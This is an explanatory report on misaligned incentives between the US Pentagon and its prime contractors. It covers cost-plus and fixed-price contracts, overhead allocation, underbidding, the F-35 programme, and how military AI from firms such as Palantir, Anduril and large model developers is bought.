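# Misaligned incentives of prime defence contractors in the development and sale of military AI

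## How governments buy weapons and AI, and what makes an incentive misaligned

Defence procurement is how a government buys weapons, software and services for its armed forces, mostly from private companies. These companies answer to shareholders as well as to the government, so they can want different things from a contract than the government does. Armed forces buy artificial intelligence (AI) through many of the same contracts as aircraft and missiles, and its sellers face many of the same pressures.

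Most of the evidence comes from the United States. The US government spent over $750 billion on procurement contracts in the 2024 fiscal year, about 60 per cent of it through the Department of Defense, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Types of Federal Procurement Contracts* (2026). The department is usually called the Pentagon, and since September 2025 the government has also called it the Department of War.

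### The buyer and its suppliers

A company that makes fighter aircraft has one large customer at home, its own government. Foreign governments may buy too, but usually only with that government's permission. The Pentagon, in turn, has a handful of prime contractors, or primes, to buy from. A prime holds the contract with the government and is responsible for the whole system, including the work of its subcontractors, sometimes hundreds of them. The government has no contract with a subcontractor, so much of what it learns about the subcontractor's work comes through the prime.

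The established primes are Lockheed Martin, RTX, Boeing, Northrop Grumman and General Dynamics. Newer defence firms such as Palantir, Anduril and Shield AI mostly build products with private money and then sell them to the military. These firms are still small by comparison. Anduril was reportedly seeking a valuation of $60 billion in March 2026, but its revenue and order backlog remained far below those of Lockheed Martin or Boeing (Fortune, 2026).

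New firms can also be primes. Palantir, a data-analysis company, leads production of TITAN, an Army ground station that gathers sensor data for targeting, and Anduril handles the hardware (Smith, 2026, *Palantir, Anduril Win $192M in Army TITAN Production Orders*). Anduril leads the team behind a prototype of the Army's new command software (U.S. Army, 2025, *Army announces Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) prototype award*).

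### From requirement to support

To buy a new missile, for example, officers first write a requirement that sets out what it must do. Several firms then work on concepts and immature technologies, usually in competition. Next, two firms (occasionally more) bid for the development contract. The winner produces the detailed design, sets up the tooling and builds units for testing. Military users then try the missile in realistic conditions. This is called operational testing, and it is separate from the developer's own tests. If the results satisfy the buyer, production begins in yearly lots, followed by spare parts, repairs and software updates for as long as the missile stays in service.

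Competition usually ends when the Pentagon awards the development contract. *The Mechanisms and Value of Competition for Major Weapon Systems* (Dominy, Arnold and colleagues, 2011), an Institute for Defense Analyses study, describes this as the normal pattern for aircraft, ships, tactical missiles and combat vehicles. Production can then run for 20 years, and the Pentagon ordinarily buys each lot from the company that won the development contract, without competition (a sole-source award).

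The price of those lots tends to stay above what a competitive market would allow. Each lot has a fixed price, so a firm that cuts its costs keeps the difference until the Pentagon negotiates the price down, which takes a year or two. Dominy and colleagues do not regard this as misconduct by either side. They draw on the economist William Rogerson, who treated these extra profits as a prize that gives firms a reason to propose what the military wants and then deliver it. The firm collects the prize lot by lot, and the military can buy fewer units or cancel if the system disappoints. This is a serious counterargument to the complaint that sole-source production leaves a firm with no reason to perform.

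However, the same study found virtually no direct evidence that the one competition that does take place, for the development contract, lowers the cost of development. This is partly because almost nobody awards such contracts without competition, so there is little to compare. The study also found that bidders for satellite contracts, which often cover both development and the few units built, with no long production run to follow, tended to propose radical designs and optimistic schedules that proved unachievable.

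GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), the yearly review by Congress's auditors, covers a portfolio of costly programmes worth more than $2.4 trillion and found that they take over 12 years on average to deliver a capability. A supplier chosen at the start may therefore face no direct rival for decades. The Pentagon's current reforms target this lack of competition. The Arms Control Association's *Pentagon, Congress Push Military Acquisition Changes* describes a new "two-to-production standard", under which programmes keep competing suppliers at least until initial production.

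### The main kinds of contract

How the government pays matters as much as whom it pays. The main families are these:

- A fixed-price contract pays an agreed price whatever the work costs the contractor, who keeps any saving and bears any overrun.
- A cost-plus contract, also called cost-reimbursement, repays the contractor's allowable costs and adds a fee, which puts most of the financial risk on the government.
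- An incentive contract is a version of either type in which the profit rises or falls with cost, delivery or performance.
- An indefinite-delivery contract fixes terms in advance and lets agencies place orders later, when they know what they need.
- An other transaction agreement is a contract form outside most procurement rules, which the Pentagon uses for prototypes and for the production that follows them.

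Other transaction agreements matter a good deal for AI. The AI company Anthropic received its 2025 award through one, for a two-year prototype worth up to $200 million. Pentagon awards through such agreements grew from $1.8 billion in 2016 to over $18 billion in 2024, according to GAO figures cited in *How Acquisition Reform Could Make Military AI More Expensive and Less Safe* (Toh and Gledhill, 2025). The Congressional Research Service's contract statistics exclude these agreements because different reporting rules apply to them, so the usual totals understate this part of the market.

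### Hidden information, hidden action and a test

Economists describe the relationship between buyer and supplier as a principal-agent problem. A principal (the government) pays an agent (the firm) to act on its behalf, but the agent has its own interests and knows things the principal does not.

Part of the problem is hidden information. The firm knows its own costs and technology better than the buyer does. Suppose a firm expects to write software for $70 million and the buyer estimates $100 million. The firm has no reason to correct the estimate, and a price of $95 million will look like a bargain to the buyer. The other part is hidden action. After signing, the buyer cannot easily see how hard the firm is trying, such as whether it has put its best engineers on the job or moved them to a bid for the next contract. If the software arrives late, the buyer may not be able to tell whether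 the problem was hard or the team was understaffed.

Dominy and colleagues point out that the Pentagon, in turn, knows more than contractors about threats and about which trade-offs between cost, schedule and performance it would accept. They add that no contract can cover every event in a long development, and that the two sides' interests "do not radically diverge" but do not coincide either. Some gap between what the firm and the buyer want is therefore normal, and the useful question is when it does damage.

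A misaligned incentive exists where the action that pays the contractor best is not the one a fully informed buyer would choose. Whether it becomes a lasting problem depends on two further conditions, which gives a test in three parts:

1. The firm's best-paying action differs from the action the buyer would want.
2. The buyer cannot verify which action the firm took.
3. The buyer cannot easily replace the firm.

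If the buyer can verify the action, it can write the action into the contract and withhold payment until the firm complies. If it can replace the firm, the prospect of losing the next order greatly reduces the need for inspection. Missile production often meets all three conditions: the firm wants to keep its cost savings as long as possible, the buyer sees the firm's costs late and incompletely, and no rival has the tooling. Each condition is a matter of degree, though. The Pentagon cannot quickly find another maker of the same missile, but it can sometimes buy a different missile.

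### Fraud, honest error and the buyer's own aims

Some bad outcomes in procurement come from fraud, which breaks the law, and others come from misaligned incentives, where the rules reward the conduct that causes them. A firm commits fraud if it certifies cost figures it knows to be false, and the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Defense Contract Pricing* points to several high-profile civil cases over Pentagon prices that involved the Justice Department. TransDigm, a maker of aircraft spare parts, profited from a misaligned incentive without needing to lie. Toh and Gledhill recount that between January 2017 and June 2019 it arranged for 95 per cent of its military contracts to fall below the value at which a supplier must certify its costs. The Pentagon's inspector general found $20.8 million in excess profits, which the company made through that threshold and other loopholes.

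A firm and a programme office may both wrongly believe that a sensor is nearly ready, even with no conflict of interest. GAO found that 18 of the 40 programmes that entered one of the Pentagon's fast-track routes between 2018 and 2025 did so with immature technologies, although the route is meant to take no more than five years. Some of that is surely misjudgement. From outside, however, honest optimism looks much like underbidding, in which a firm offers a price below its expected cost to win a contract and hopes to recover the loss on later work. A single overrun is not enough to tell them apart, and a pattern across many contracts is better evidence.

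Incentive problems also arise within government, and Rogerson (1994), in *Economic Incentives and the Defense Procurement Process*, considered them alongside those between government and firms. An officer who wants money for a programme has reason to promise Congress a low cost and an early delivery date. Bieler (2010), in *How Incentives and Overpromising by Public Officials Contribute to Cost*, traced part of the shortfall in American weapons programmes to such promises.

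Neglect by the buyer can do as much harm as a contractor hiding problems. In 2018 the Army hired Microsoft to develop an augmented-reality headset for soldiers. Four years later the inspector general found that officials had still not defined the minimum level of user acceptance the headset had to reach, and warned that the Army could waste up to $21.88 billion on equipment soldiers might not want.

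### What military AI covers and who sells it

Military AI in this market falls roughly into targeting and decision software, autonomous aircraft and drones, and general-purpose models.

The leading example of targeting software is Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence from many sources and speeds up the choice of targets. Its users grew from about 50,000 in January 2026 to over 100,000 by September, during the war with Iran, according to officials quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). The contract ceiling is above $1 billion. The Army also ordered TITAN systems from Palantir and Anduril for $192 million, with eight due over 18 months (DefenseScoop, *Army’s TITAN platform moving into production phase with $192M delivery award*, 2026). In August 2026, *Pentagon hands Palantir up to $244M in no-bid work* (Wakeman, 2026) reported a memo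 in which the Pentagon told agencies to find uses for Palantir's software but did not address the justifications that sole-source work requires.

The largest American effort in autonomous aircraft is the Collaborative Combat Aircraft, an uncrewed jet meant to fly alongside piloted fighters. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts* announced production contracts for the aircraft with General Atomics and Anduril, and a separate pool of six vendors for the software that flies the missions. Established primes and newer firms compete for the software work, since the pool consists of Anduril, General Atomics, Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman, RTX's Collins Aerospace and Shield AI. Anduril also holds a broader ten-year contract for software, hardware and services, worth up to $20 billion. U.S. Army (2026) describes that sum as a maximum, not an obligated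 amount, and the same caution applies to most headline figures in this market.

General-purpose models, which run chatbots and office assistants, come from AI companies with large civilian businesses. In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office made awards of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI (CDAO, 2025). The resulting prototypes became the basis for tools now on the Pentagon's classified networks, according to contract papers that Biddle (2026) obtained through a lawsuit.

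### What AI changes for the buyer

It is harder to measure how well a model recognises vehicles than to measure an aircraft's range, because the model's accuracy depends on how closely the images it processes in war resemble its training data, and the seller may be the only party that knows what that data contained. Toh and Gledhill observe that technology contractors often reveal little about how they train and refine their systems. The buyer holds some of the important data itself, especially classified data. But James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, said at the conference Harper covered that the department cannot train a model on classified data in commercial data centres, and so wants to pay for secure ones of its own.

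The product also changes after delivery. An operational test covers the version the soldiers used, and the next update may behave differently. The buyer has to choose between accepting updates it has not fully tested and keeping a model that will soon be old.

Rapid change can help the buyer by making suppliers easier to replace. Early in 2026 the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic, which wanted contract terms restricting the use of its models for mass surveillance of US citizens and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon insisted on availability for all lawful purposes and designated the company a supply-chain risk. By September about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved to other models, according to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Michael was defending the decision while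 the two sides were in court, so he may have made the transition sound smoother than it was. Even so, the work on Maven had moved months earlier, and Palantir's platform stayed in place while the models inside it changed. The replacement condition in the test can therefore fail for one layer of a system and hold for another.

The hardest part of buying military AI is specifying good performance in advance. Under the 2025 agreements, the companies agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making", a standard that no test could show they had failed to meet. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reported a more specific attempt, in a contract document that sought "minimal refusal rates" from OpenAI's model. OpenAI says that the document was a draft and that it rejected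 the clause. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation. Whether or not it was signed, the phrase sets no maximum rate and does not specify which requests to measure, and a model could meet it by answering every question badly.

For the Collaborative Combat Aircraft, the Air Force has tried to avoid writing such a definition. It will pay the full licence fee for the mission software only if the product matches the needs and feedback of its operators, and it will run two six-month rounds of competition before choosing a main supplier by summer 2027. It can still buy licences from any of the six vendors over the six years of the contract, and it owns the reference architecture that all their software must follow. This weakens two of the three conditions, because the Air Force relies on operators' experience instead of a specification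 and already has rival vendors under contract.

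## Cost-plus contracts and payment for effort

The Air Force plans to pay in full for mission software only if it satisfies operators, which requires firms willing to cover much of their own cost until then. Few firms would do that for an entire new aircraft. For development on that scale, the Pentagon has often used cost-plus contracts, which pay for the work as it happens. They cover labour, materials and a share of the firm's overhead (costs such as buildings and management that serve many products), plus a fee.

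Contrary to a common complaint, a firm with a cost-plus contract does not directly earn more by running late and over budget, because the fee does not rise with the cost. But extra cost can still benefit the firm indirectly, and several of these benefits depend on hours worked. This is a problem for a buyer that wants its software suppliers to use AI, which may reduce those hours.

### How the fee works

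In a cost-plus-fixed-fee contract the two sides agree on an estimated cost and on a fee in dollars, F, before the work starts:

payment = actual cost + F

A cost-plus-incentive-fee contract makes the fee depend on how the actual cost compares with a target. The share ratio sets how the government and the contractor split any difference:

fee = target fee + contractor's share × (target cost − actual cost)

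The fee must stay between an agreed minimum and maximum. In this example, the target cost is $100 million, the target fee is $8 million and the contractor's share is 20 per cent, with a minimum fee of $2 million and a maximum of $12 million. For comparison, the last column shows a fee of 8 per cent of actual cost, which is illegal.

| Actual cost | Fixed fee | Incentive fee | 8% of actual cost (illegal) |
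|---|---|---|---|
| $90m | $8m | $10m | $7.2m |
| $100m | $8m | $8m | $8m |
| $120m | $8m | $4m | $9.6m |
| $140m | $8m | $2m | $11.2m |

At $120 million the fixed fee is still $8 million, but the incentive fee falls to $4 million, so the firm bears $4 million of the $20 million overrun and the government pays the other $16 million. At $130 million the incentive fee reaches its minimum. Further costs no longer reduce the firm's fee, so the fee gives it no incentive to control costs on the contracts with the largest overruns.

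The estimate also acts as a ceiling, which the contractor exceeds at its own risk unless the contracting officer approves more money. In practice, the officer may have to choose between approving the extra money and abandoning a half-finished missile.

The firm's obligations depend on the form of the contract. The *FAR Overhaul*, the 2026 revision of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the government's main procurement rulebook, keeps two forms of fixed-fee contract. The completion form normally requires the contractor to deliver a specified end product before it can collect the whole fee. The term form requires a set level of effort, in hours of work, over a set period, and the contractor collects its fee at the end if the government considers the performance satisfactory.

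### The ban on percentage-of-cost fees

*Rethinking Contracting Norms for a Modern Defense Industrial Base*, an article in the newsletter Defense Tech and Acquisition, repeats a common complaint: "More delays = more revenue with a fixed percentage of fees". Delays do increase revenue, but on a single contract a fixed fee shrinks as a percentage of cost when costs grow. In the example above, it falls from 8 per cent at $100 million to 6.7 per cent at $120 million.

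Fees that grew with cost were once common. Roser (1984), in *Cost-Plus-Percentage-of-Costs in Government Contracts*, traced them to the building trades of the late nineteenth century. The US government adopted them on a large scale in the First World War, when many manufacturers refused to quote a fixed price for unfamiliar weapons or added large contingencies to their quotes. In July 1917 a conference of federal departments warned that a percentage fee tempted contractors to inflate their own costs and those of their subcontractors. Congress banned such fees in war housing contracts in 1918 and extended the ban to much of military procurement in 1940, as it prepared for war.

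The 1940 act prohibited percentage-of-cost contracts but allowed fixed-fee ones. Congress repeated the ban in wartime legislation and again in the Armed Services Procurement Act of 1947. The ban is now in two sections of the U.S. Code titled *Cost contracts*, one for the armed forces and one for civilian agencies.

The courts and the government's auditors use four signs to identify a banned contract: the percentage is set in advance, it applies to actual costs, nobody knows the total at signing, and the total rises as the contractor spends more. A fixed fee does not meet this test, but the auditors have not always accepted an agency's description of a fee as fixed. Roser recounts a contract for aircraft services in Burma under which the US Agency for International Development paid a management fee that rose in steps with the monthly bill, from $250 on bills of up to $5,000 to $1,750 on bills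 of up to $20,000. The agency described these as several different fixed fees, but the auditors ruled the contract illegal.

But the ban covers only one formula and leaves many other bad incentives in place. In *Muschany v. United States* (1945), an agent who obtained land for an ordnance plant earned 5 per cent of whatever each owner received, so the commission rose with the price of the land. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the purchases did not break the 1940 act because the government knew the full price of each plot when it accepted the owner's offer.

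The law bans fees set as a percentage of actual cost, but its most important gap is that it allows fees set as a percentage of estimated cost, up to 15 per cent of the estimate for research and development and 10 per cent for most other work. A firm therefore cannot raise its fee by overspending on its current contract, but a higher estimate on the next one can legally bring a higher fee.

### How extra cost still pays

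The simplest effect of cost-plus contracts is that an overrun costs the firm little or nothing. Williamson (1967), in *The Economics of Defense Contracting*, pointed out that keeping costs down is unpleasant because managers have to press their staff and turn down requests. Under a fixed fee, they can relax that pressure without reducing the firm's profit. A wartime article, *Profit Limitation Controls Prior to the Present War*, had already observed that a fixed dollar fee removes the reward for waste but gives a firm no incentive to reduce costs. Before its 2026 revision, the FAR described these contracts as giving "only a minimum incentive to control costs", according to the Congressional Research Service.

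Williamson doubted that reputation would make up for this by preventing firms that overrun badly from winning the next competition. A contractor can always point to wage rises, design changes or new technology. These causes are easy to establish but hard to quantify, so the buyer again faces the hidden-action problem and cannot tell how much of an overrun the firm could have avoided.

A firm short of engineers does have a reason to finish, because earning $8 million for $120 million of work is a poorer use of their time than earning $8 million for $100 million of work. The incentive to let work drag on is strongest for a firm with spare staff.

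Defence firms often want more staff than their current work needs. Williamson argued that the Pentagon judged bidders partly on the plant and skilled staff they already had, so a firm that kept engineers on a cost-plus project, with the government paying their salaries, improved its chances of winning the next one. Firms also had reason to do work in-house that a specialist supplier could do more cheaply, since this built skills for later bids. Volatile sales may explain why firms worried about staffing. In Williamson's figures, the annual sales of leading aerospace firms between 1954 and 1963 typically deviated from their trend by 18 per cent of average sales, against roughly 7 to 11 per cent in chemicals, electrical equipment, steel and aluminium. A cost-plus contract is a convenient way to keep a team between booms. The evidence that firms did so comes mainly from Frederic Scherer, another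 economist of the period, whose account of firms hoarding engineers and skilled workers Williamson quoted.

Overhead gives firms a more surprising reason to spend. *Overhead Allocation and Incentives for Cost Minimization in Defense Procurement* (Rogerson, 1992) starts from the fact that defence firms usually divided overhead among their products in proportion to the direct labour each one used. For example, a firm might have one defence product, whose price follows its cost, and one commercial product, whose price the market sets. If each uses $100 of direct labour and the firm has $300 of overhead, each product carries $150 of overhead and has an accounting cost of $250.

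Now the firm wastes $100 on extra labour for the defence product. That product now accounts for two-thirds of the labour, so it is allocated two-thirds of the overhead, or $200. Its accounting cost rises to $400, and its price rises with it. The firm has spent an extra $100 and is paid an extra $150. The $50 gain is overhead previously allocated to the commercial product, whose price doesn't fall because the market sets it.

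Using the overhead rates of four large aerospace contractors, Rogerson calculated that an extra dollar of direct labour on a well-funded sole-source contract brought in between $1.20 and $1.44. Rogerson estimated that any gain from the fee was far smaller, perhaps 2 cents on the dollar or less. These figures were calculated from accounting data and do not show that firms actually wasted labour. The result also holds only if the prices of some of the firm's products do not follow cost. A firm that did only fully reimbursed work would recover its overhead anyway and gain nothing by shifting it between products.

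Few firms would waste money so openly, and Rogerson expected the effect to appear instead in ordinary production choices, such as too little automation and too little subcontracting on work whose price follows cost. The firm can forecast its costs honestly and then spend what it forecast. Auditors are good at checking whether a firm spent the money, but poor at judging whether it needed to. The effect also extends to fixed-price contracts, since the Pentagon negotiates many sole-source fixed prices from the same cost forecasts.

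Finally, an overrun on one contract can raise the fee on the next. Suppose the $100 million job in the earlier example finished at $120 million and the Pentagon then orders a similar one. The firm can now use its records to justify an estimate of $120 million. At 8 per cent, its fee would be $9.6 million, which is $1.6 million more than if it had kept to the target. A fixed-fee contractor would have lost nothing on the first job, whereas one that bore 20 per cent of the overrun would have lost $4 million and would need three such follow-on contracts to recover it. Even a modest share ratio therefore helps deter overruns, unless the firm expects a long series of orders.

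### A hypothetical: AI that saves 40 per cent of the hours

These incentives all reward labour, and AI coding tools reduce it. Suppose, hypothetically, that a contractor prices a piece of military software at 100,000 hours at $150 an hour, plus a fee of 8 per cent of estimated cost. It then adopts an AI tool that does 40 per cent of the work. Leaving aside the price of the tool, the next contract of the same size looks like this:

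| | First estimate | Next estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Hours | 100,000 | 60,000 |
| Cost at $150 an hour | $15m | $9m |
| Fee at 8% | $1.2m | $0.72m |
| Total price | $16.2m | $9.72m |

The tool does not reduce the fee on the contract already signed. If the contract is for a finished product, the firm delivers it at lower cost and still collects its $1.2 million fee. If the contract is for a level of effort, the firm still owes 100,000 hours, however much of the work the tool could do.

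The loss comes on the next contract, where the firm's fee falls by $480,000 and its revenue by $6.48 million. Much of that revenue would have gone on wages, so it is not lost profit. But if $60 of the $150 hourly cost covers overhead that does not shrink when staff leave, losing 40,000 hours leaves $2.4 million of overhead that the firm must charge to other contracts or bear itself. That is five times the lost fee, so in this example, as in Rogerson's analysis, overhead matters more than the fee.

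The firm could ask for a higher percentage fee or a higher hourly rate. Keeping its $1.2 million fee on $9 million of work would take a fee of 13.3 per cent, which is legal for research and development but above the 10 per cent cap for most other work. Once the tool saved about 47 per cent of the hours, the fee needed would exceed even the 15 per cent cap for research and development. The firm could instead ask for $250 an hour because each hour now produces more, which might be fair but would probably meet resistance. *Rethinking Contracting Norms for a Modern Defense Industrial Base* describes a similar difficulty with paying for talent. Four exceptional engineers at $500,000 each may cost less in total than twenty average ones at $150,000, yet the Pentagon audits proposed labour rates, and firms complain of rigid job categories and caps on pay.

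Two things could prevent the loss. If the buyer has a long list of features it wants, the firm can use the saved hours to build more of them, and the government gets more software for the same money. A rival could also offer the job at 60,000 hours, which would force the firm to match it. The problem is worst where the buyer wants a fixed piece of work, cannot see how much the tool saves and has no other supplier, which are the conditions of the test for a lasting misalignment.

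The Department of Defense's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 16* (2026) told the Pentagon's contracting officers to use revised rules from March 16, 2026. The rules cover payment for hours but do not specifically address AI. One type of contract pays a fixed sum for a set amount of effort on research whose result nobody can define in advance. Officers may use it only with reasonable assurance that less effort would not achieve the same result. An officer who knows that an AI tool can cut the hours by 40 per cent would struggle to give that assurance.

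An executive order of April 30, 2026 requires the agency head to approve Pentagon contracts of $100 million or more that are not fixed-price or that pay for a level of effort. The hypothetical contract, at about $16 million, is far below that threshold. The order also exempts research and development and the pre-production development of major systems, which probably include much custom military AI.

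The incentive to bill more hours does not apply to products sold as commercial items, because contracting officers may not buy them on a cost-plus basis. A firm that sells software licences at a set price keeps the benefit of any hours its AI tools save, at least until the price changes. The problem therefore mainly affects custom development and integration, where the supplier still bills for labour. Rogerson's analysis suggests that firms doing both kinds of work will adopt AI more slowly on their cost-plus projects. Comparing hours on similar projects within the same firm would be a good way to test this.

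### The F-35's development

Critics of cost-plus contracting often point to the F-35 fighter, which Lockheed Martin developed under a cost-plus contract. The Pentagon started the programme in 2001. By early 2011 it expected development to cost $56.4 billion and finish in 2018, according to GAO's *Case Study 5* (2011). That was 26 per cent more and five years later than the baseline then in force. The Pentagon had already revised its original plan, so the comparison leaves out any growth before that baseline.

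GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2020) reported that the restructuring that began in 2010 added $162.7 billion to the programme's estimated cost and delayed deliveries by five to six years. That total includes buying the aircraft as well as designing them, so it cannot all be attributed to the development contract.

Official explanations of the F-35's cost growth mostly concern the plan and the technology. GAO identified two main causes. The Pentagon began development without adequate knowledge of the critical technologies or a solid design, and it began building aircraft while engineers were still refining key components. The Institute for Defense Analyses (2010) found that errors in the estimate the Pentagon relied on when it decided to start development added 23 per cent to the average cost per aircraft. Among other things, the estimators had used the wrong labour rates and assumed too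 light an airframe. *Root Cause Analyses of Nunn-McCurdy Breaches, Volume 1* (Blickstein, Boito et al., 2011) compared the F-35 with a destroyer, a helicopter and a satellite system that had also breached legal limits on cost growth. All four had started from cost estimates that were too low and had suffered from funding problems.

A fixed-price contract would have moved more of the bill to Lockheed Martin, at least on paper, but it would not have made the airframe lighter. Cost-plus terms may still have contributed to the problem, because a firm that expects the government to cover its costs has little reason to object to an optimistic plan or to starting with immature technology. How much they contributed is hard to say. Contracting officers are supposed to use cost-plus contracts only when they cannot define the work or estimate its cost well enough for a fixed price, so these contracts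 go to harder projects. If cost-plus programmes overrun more often, the difficulty of the work could explain some of the difference.

The end of the programme illustrates payment for effort more directly. In 2017 the programme office expected the last development tests to finish five months late, at an added cost of $532 million, or roughly $106 million a month. GAO expected a delay of twelve months and an added cost of more than $1.7 billion, or roughly $142 million a month. A delay means paying for test aircraft, facilities and engineers for longer, and under a cost-plus contract the government pays most of that cost. The figures are not evidence that Lockheed Martin slowed the tests down, but the firm had less reason to hurry than if it had been paying for the delay itself.

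### Why buyers still use cost-plus contracts

Governments still use cost-plus contracts because fixed-price contracts can cost more. Suppose a new system is equally likely to cost $80 million or $160 million to develop, and nobody can tell which. Under a cost-plus contract with an $8 million fee, the government pays $128 million on average. If the government instead insists on a fixed price, and the only capable firm cannot survive a loss of more than $10 million, the firm has to charge at least $150 million. The government then pays at least $22 million more on average, purely to insure the firm against the higher cost. In this invented case, the cost-plus contract is cheaper unless weak cost control adds more than $22 million, or about 18 per cent, to the average development cost.

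Williamson explained why the premium can be so large. A firm with many small independent projects can offset losses on some with gains on others, but a firm with one enormous weapon programme cannot. The government has a far larger portfolio, so it can bear the risk more cheaply. It could in principle pay firms enough to accept the risk, but Congress and the public tend to object when a weapons maker earns large profits. Officials therefore reimburse costs and pay a fixed fee, which protects the firm from ruinous losses and avoids a scandal over its profits.

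A cost-plus contract also makes it easier to change the design. In the First World War, supporters of these contracts valued them because builders could start almost at once, without waiting for detailed plans. This flexibility also helps with an experimental AI system, where engineers may learn only from early trials which sensor data are useful or which decisions soldiers want the software to support. Under a fixed-price contract, the government has to negotiate each resulting change with a supplier that already holds the contract. Under a cost-plus contract, engineers can often make the change without that negotiation, though the fee may change if the scope does.

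Williamson thought some of this uncertainty was avoidable, and that both the military and its contractors had reasons to like it, because they could defend almost any result of an unpredictable project. Williamson expected little from better profit formulas or closer monitoring while the Pentagon kept buying enormous systems as single packages, and proposed dividing them into parts that firms could develop separately. Software is easier to divide than a fighter jet. A contracting officer can pay on a cost-plus basis for an experiment to find out whether a model can recognise vehicles in poor weather, and set a fixed price for the ordinary software around it. Similarly, under the 2026 rules, officers who cannot fix the price of a whole contract must consider fixing it for part, and should avoid staying with cost-plus once experience allows firmer pricing.

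## Fixed-price contracts and underbidding to win

Once an officer can name a sensible price for a job, a fixed-price contract makes thrift pay. The firm's profit is the agreed price minus whatever the work costs:

profit = price − actual cost

If the $100 million job from the cost-plus example had a fixed price of $108 million, a firm that finished it for $90 million would earn $18 million, compared with $10 million under the cost-plus incentive contract. If the work cost $120 million, the firm would lose $12 million, whereas the incentive contract would still pay it a $4 million fee. Because the firm's own money is at stake, the government has much less need to audit its hours.

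A fixed price also removes the reluctance to use AI tools. Suppose the firm in the earlier software example has agreed to a fixed price of $16.2 million and then finds a tool that cuts its costs from $15 million to $9 million. It keeps the extra $6 million, so it will want to use the tool at once. The buyer gains only at the next negotiation, and only if it learns of the saving or a rival offers a lower price.

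Large weapons contracts are often fixed-price incentive contracts. The government and the firm split any overrun up to a ceiling price, and the firm pays for everything above it.

### What the price does not cover

Under a fixed-price contract, a firm profits equally from a dollar saved through a better method or by skipping a test. Suppose a contract requires a model to recognise 90 per cent of the vehicles in an agreed set of images, nearly all taken in daylight. Collecting and labelling night images would cost the firm $3 million. If the firm leaves them out, it still passes the test and earns $3 million more, and the army discovers that the model performs poorly at night only after putting it into use.

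Economists explain this as a problem of rewarding only one of several tasks, since strong rewards for cutting costs draw effort away from anything the contract does not measure. *Auctions Versus Negotiations in Procurement* (Bajari, McMillan and Tadelis, 2003) applies this explanation to private building work, where cost incentives also put pressure on quality.

A fixed price also covers only the work in the contract. Any other work is a change, and courts have held that the contractor is entitled to payment for it. By then the competition is over and no other company has the half-built system, so if a change would cost the firm $2 million and is worth $10 million to the buyer, the firm can ask for almost any price in between. A bidder who spots a gap in the specification can therefore offer a low price for the work described and make up the money on the work left out.

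Road building gives some idea of how much contract changes can cost. In *Bidding for Incomplete Contracts*, Bajari, Houghton and Tadelis estimated from highway paving contracts that adapting a contract after signing costs about 10 per cent of the winning bid on average. Bidders allowed for this in their offers. Not all of it is profiteering, since disputes and interrupted work cost the contractor money too.

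### Underbidding as a calculation

Suppose a firm expects to lose $50 million on a fixed-price development contract. It estimates a 50 per cent chance that the system will go into production, in which case it will earn a margin of $200 million on the follow-on work.

expected gain = 0.5 × $200m − $50m = $50m

The firm should bid below cost, as it should whenever the chance of follow-on work is above 25 per cent. For a rival with the same prospects, the contract would still be worth winning at an expected loss of up to $100 million, so competition pushes the bids down further. Rogerson describes production profits as a prize, and here bidders pay for that prize in advance by accepting a loss on the contract.

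But the expected gain depends on when the follow-on margin arrives. If it arrives eight years later and the firm discounts at 8 per cent a year, the $200 million is worth about $108 million at signing, and the expected gain shrinks to $4 million. Underbidding is most attractive to a firm that is patient, rich and confident that nobody can take the follow-on work from it. That confidence is often justified, for reasons of data and tooling covered under lock-in.

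A buyer who understood the bargain might accept paying $50 million too little now and perhaps too much later. But officials who believe the low price may start a programme that they would have rejected at its true cost, or choose it over a cheaper alternative whose bidder was honest. Once the work starts, a firm that is losing money also has the strongest reason to trim unspecified quality and to bill for every change.

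An overrun can follow a low bid without any such calculation. In *Competition under Incomplete Contracts and the Design of Procurement Policies*, Carril, Gonzalez-Lira and Walker (2026) compared contracts on either side of the $25,000 expected value above which the Pentagon must advertise them. They found that advertising raised the number of bids by about 60 per cent and lowered prices by 6 per cent. It also raised the probability of a cost overrun by 7 per cent and of a delay by 8 per cent, mainly in services and more complex purchases.

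Most of the deterioration occurred because different firms won, and little because the same firms behaved worse under pressure. Open competition had attracted firms that bid low and were not very good. The contracts were all worth between $10,000 and $40,000, so the result may not apply to a fighter aircraft, where there are few bidders and they know exactly what follow-on work is worth. But it is a reason not to assume that every low bid is strategic.

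### Simple work and complex work

Bajari and Tadelis (2001) argued in *Incentives versus Transaction Costs* that a fixed price suits simple projects despite these distortions, while cost reimbursement suits complex ones. In their model, the buyer chooses how fully to describe the project and whether to pay a fixed price or cost-plus.

Let τ be the probability that the description covers whatever happens, so that 1 − τ is the chance that the work will need a change. A fixed price gives the builder a reason to economise, so the project costs less: C(fixed) is below C(cost-plus). If a change becomes necessary, however, the two sides have to haggle under a fixed price, and the buyer ends up with a project of lower value: V(fixed) is below V(cost-plus). In the simplified version that Bajari and colleagues set out, the fixed price is the better choice when

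C(cost-plus) − C(fixed) > (1 − τ) × [V(cost-plus) − V(fixed)]

If a fixed price would save $10 million but haggling over a change would destroy $40 million of value, the buyer should choose the fixed price only when the chance of a change is below 25 per cent.

A complex project costs more than a simple one to describe to any given standard, and each further improvement to the description also costs more. The buyer therefore leaves more gaps, which makes later changes more likely and a cost-plus contract the better choice. A buyer who does choose a fixed price should spend more on the design beforehand, because gaps will cost it more than they would under cost-plus.

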